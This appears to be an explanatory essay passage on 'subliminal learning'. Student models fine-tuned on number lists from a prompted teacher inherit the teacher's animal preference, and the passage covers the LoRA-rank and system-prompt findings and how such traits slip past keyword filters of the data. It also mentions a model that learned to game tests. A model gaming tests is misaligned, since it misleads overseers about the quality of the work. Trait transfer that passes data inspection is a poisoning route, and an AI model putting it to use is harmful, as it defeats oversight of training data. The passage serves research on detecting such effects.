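OpenAI could search for "goblin" because the word appeared in the data. Cloud and colleagues described a harder case in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the design as follows:

1. A system prompt tells a model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
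2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although no cat appeared in its training data. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. But the student and the teacher had to start from the same weights, and the preference did not pass between models built on different base models.

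A network with two weights, u and v, shows why the starting point can matter. Suppose u is the logit for naming cats and u + v determines which numbers the network writes. The teacher and the student both start at (0, 0). Training the teacher to prefer cats raises its u to 1, so its number output also becomes 1. The student is then trained to match only this number output. Gradient descent changes both of its weights equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5), so the student acquires half of the teacher's preference for cats. A student that started at (0, 2) would end at (−0.5, 1.5) and be less likely to name cats than before. This is only loosely comparable to the experiment with cats, where a prompt changes the teacher's behaviour and its weights stay the same.

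Nief and colleagues argue that the effect depends on fine-tuning with LoRA, a common memory-saving method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. LoRA's rank sets how complex this addition can be. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about a favourite animal. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. One possible reason is that a network can fit the numbers without changing what it says about animals when training can adjust all its weights.

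The effect also depended on the system prompt. The student trained at rank 32 was fine-tuned entirely with Qwen's default system prompt. When the researchers tested it with an empty prompt, its mentions of wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Most of the effect came from computation at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt. Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile by-product of such settings. They couldn't examine the original results with OpenAI's models in the same way because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

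Even a fragile effect is a problem for anyone who tries to trace a behaviour by reading the training data. Someone checking the answers would find nothing wrong, as with the honest programs that led a model to game tests. Researchers can still trace the behaviour by comparing trained models. They can train another student on numbers from a teacher that had no prompt about cats. If only the first student prefers cats, the teacher's prompt caused the preference.

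The numbers must therefore contain some trace of the prompt. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found it in the tokens where the teacher and the student would have made different predictions. When they excluded those tokens from fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. The tokens were ordinary digits, so a filter for animal words, like the one OpenAI used against goblins, would not have removed them.
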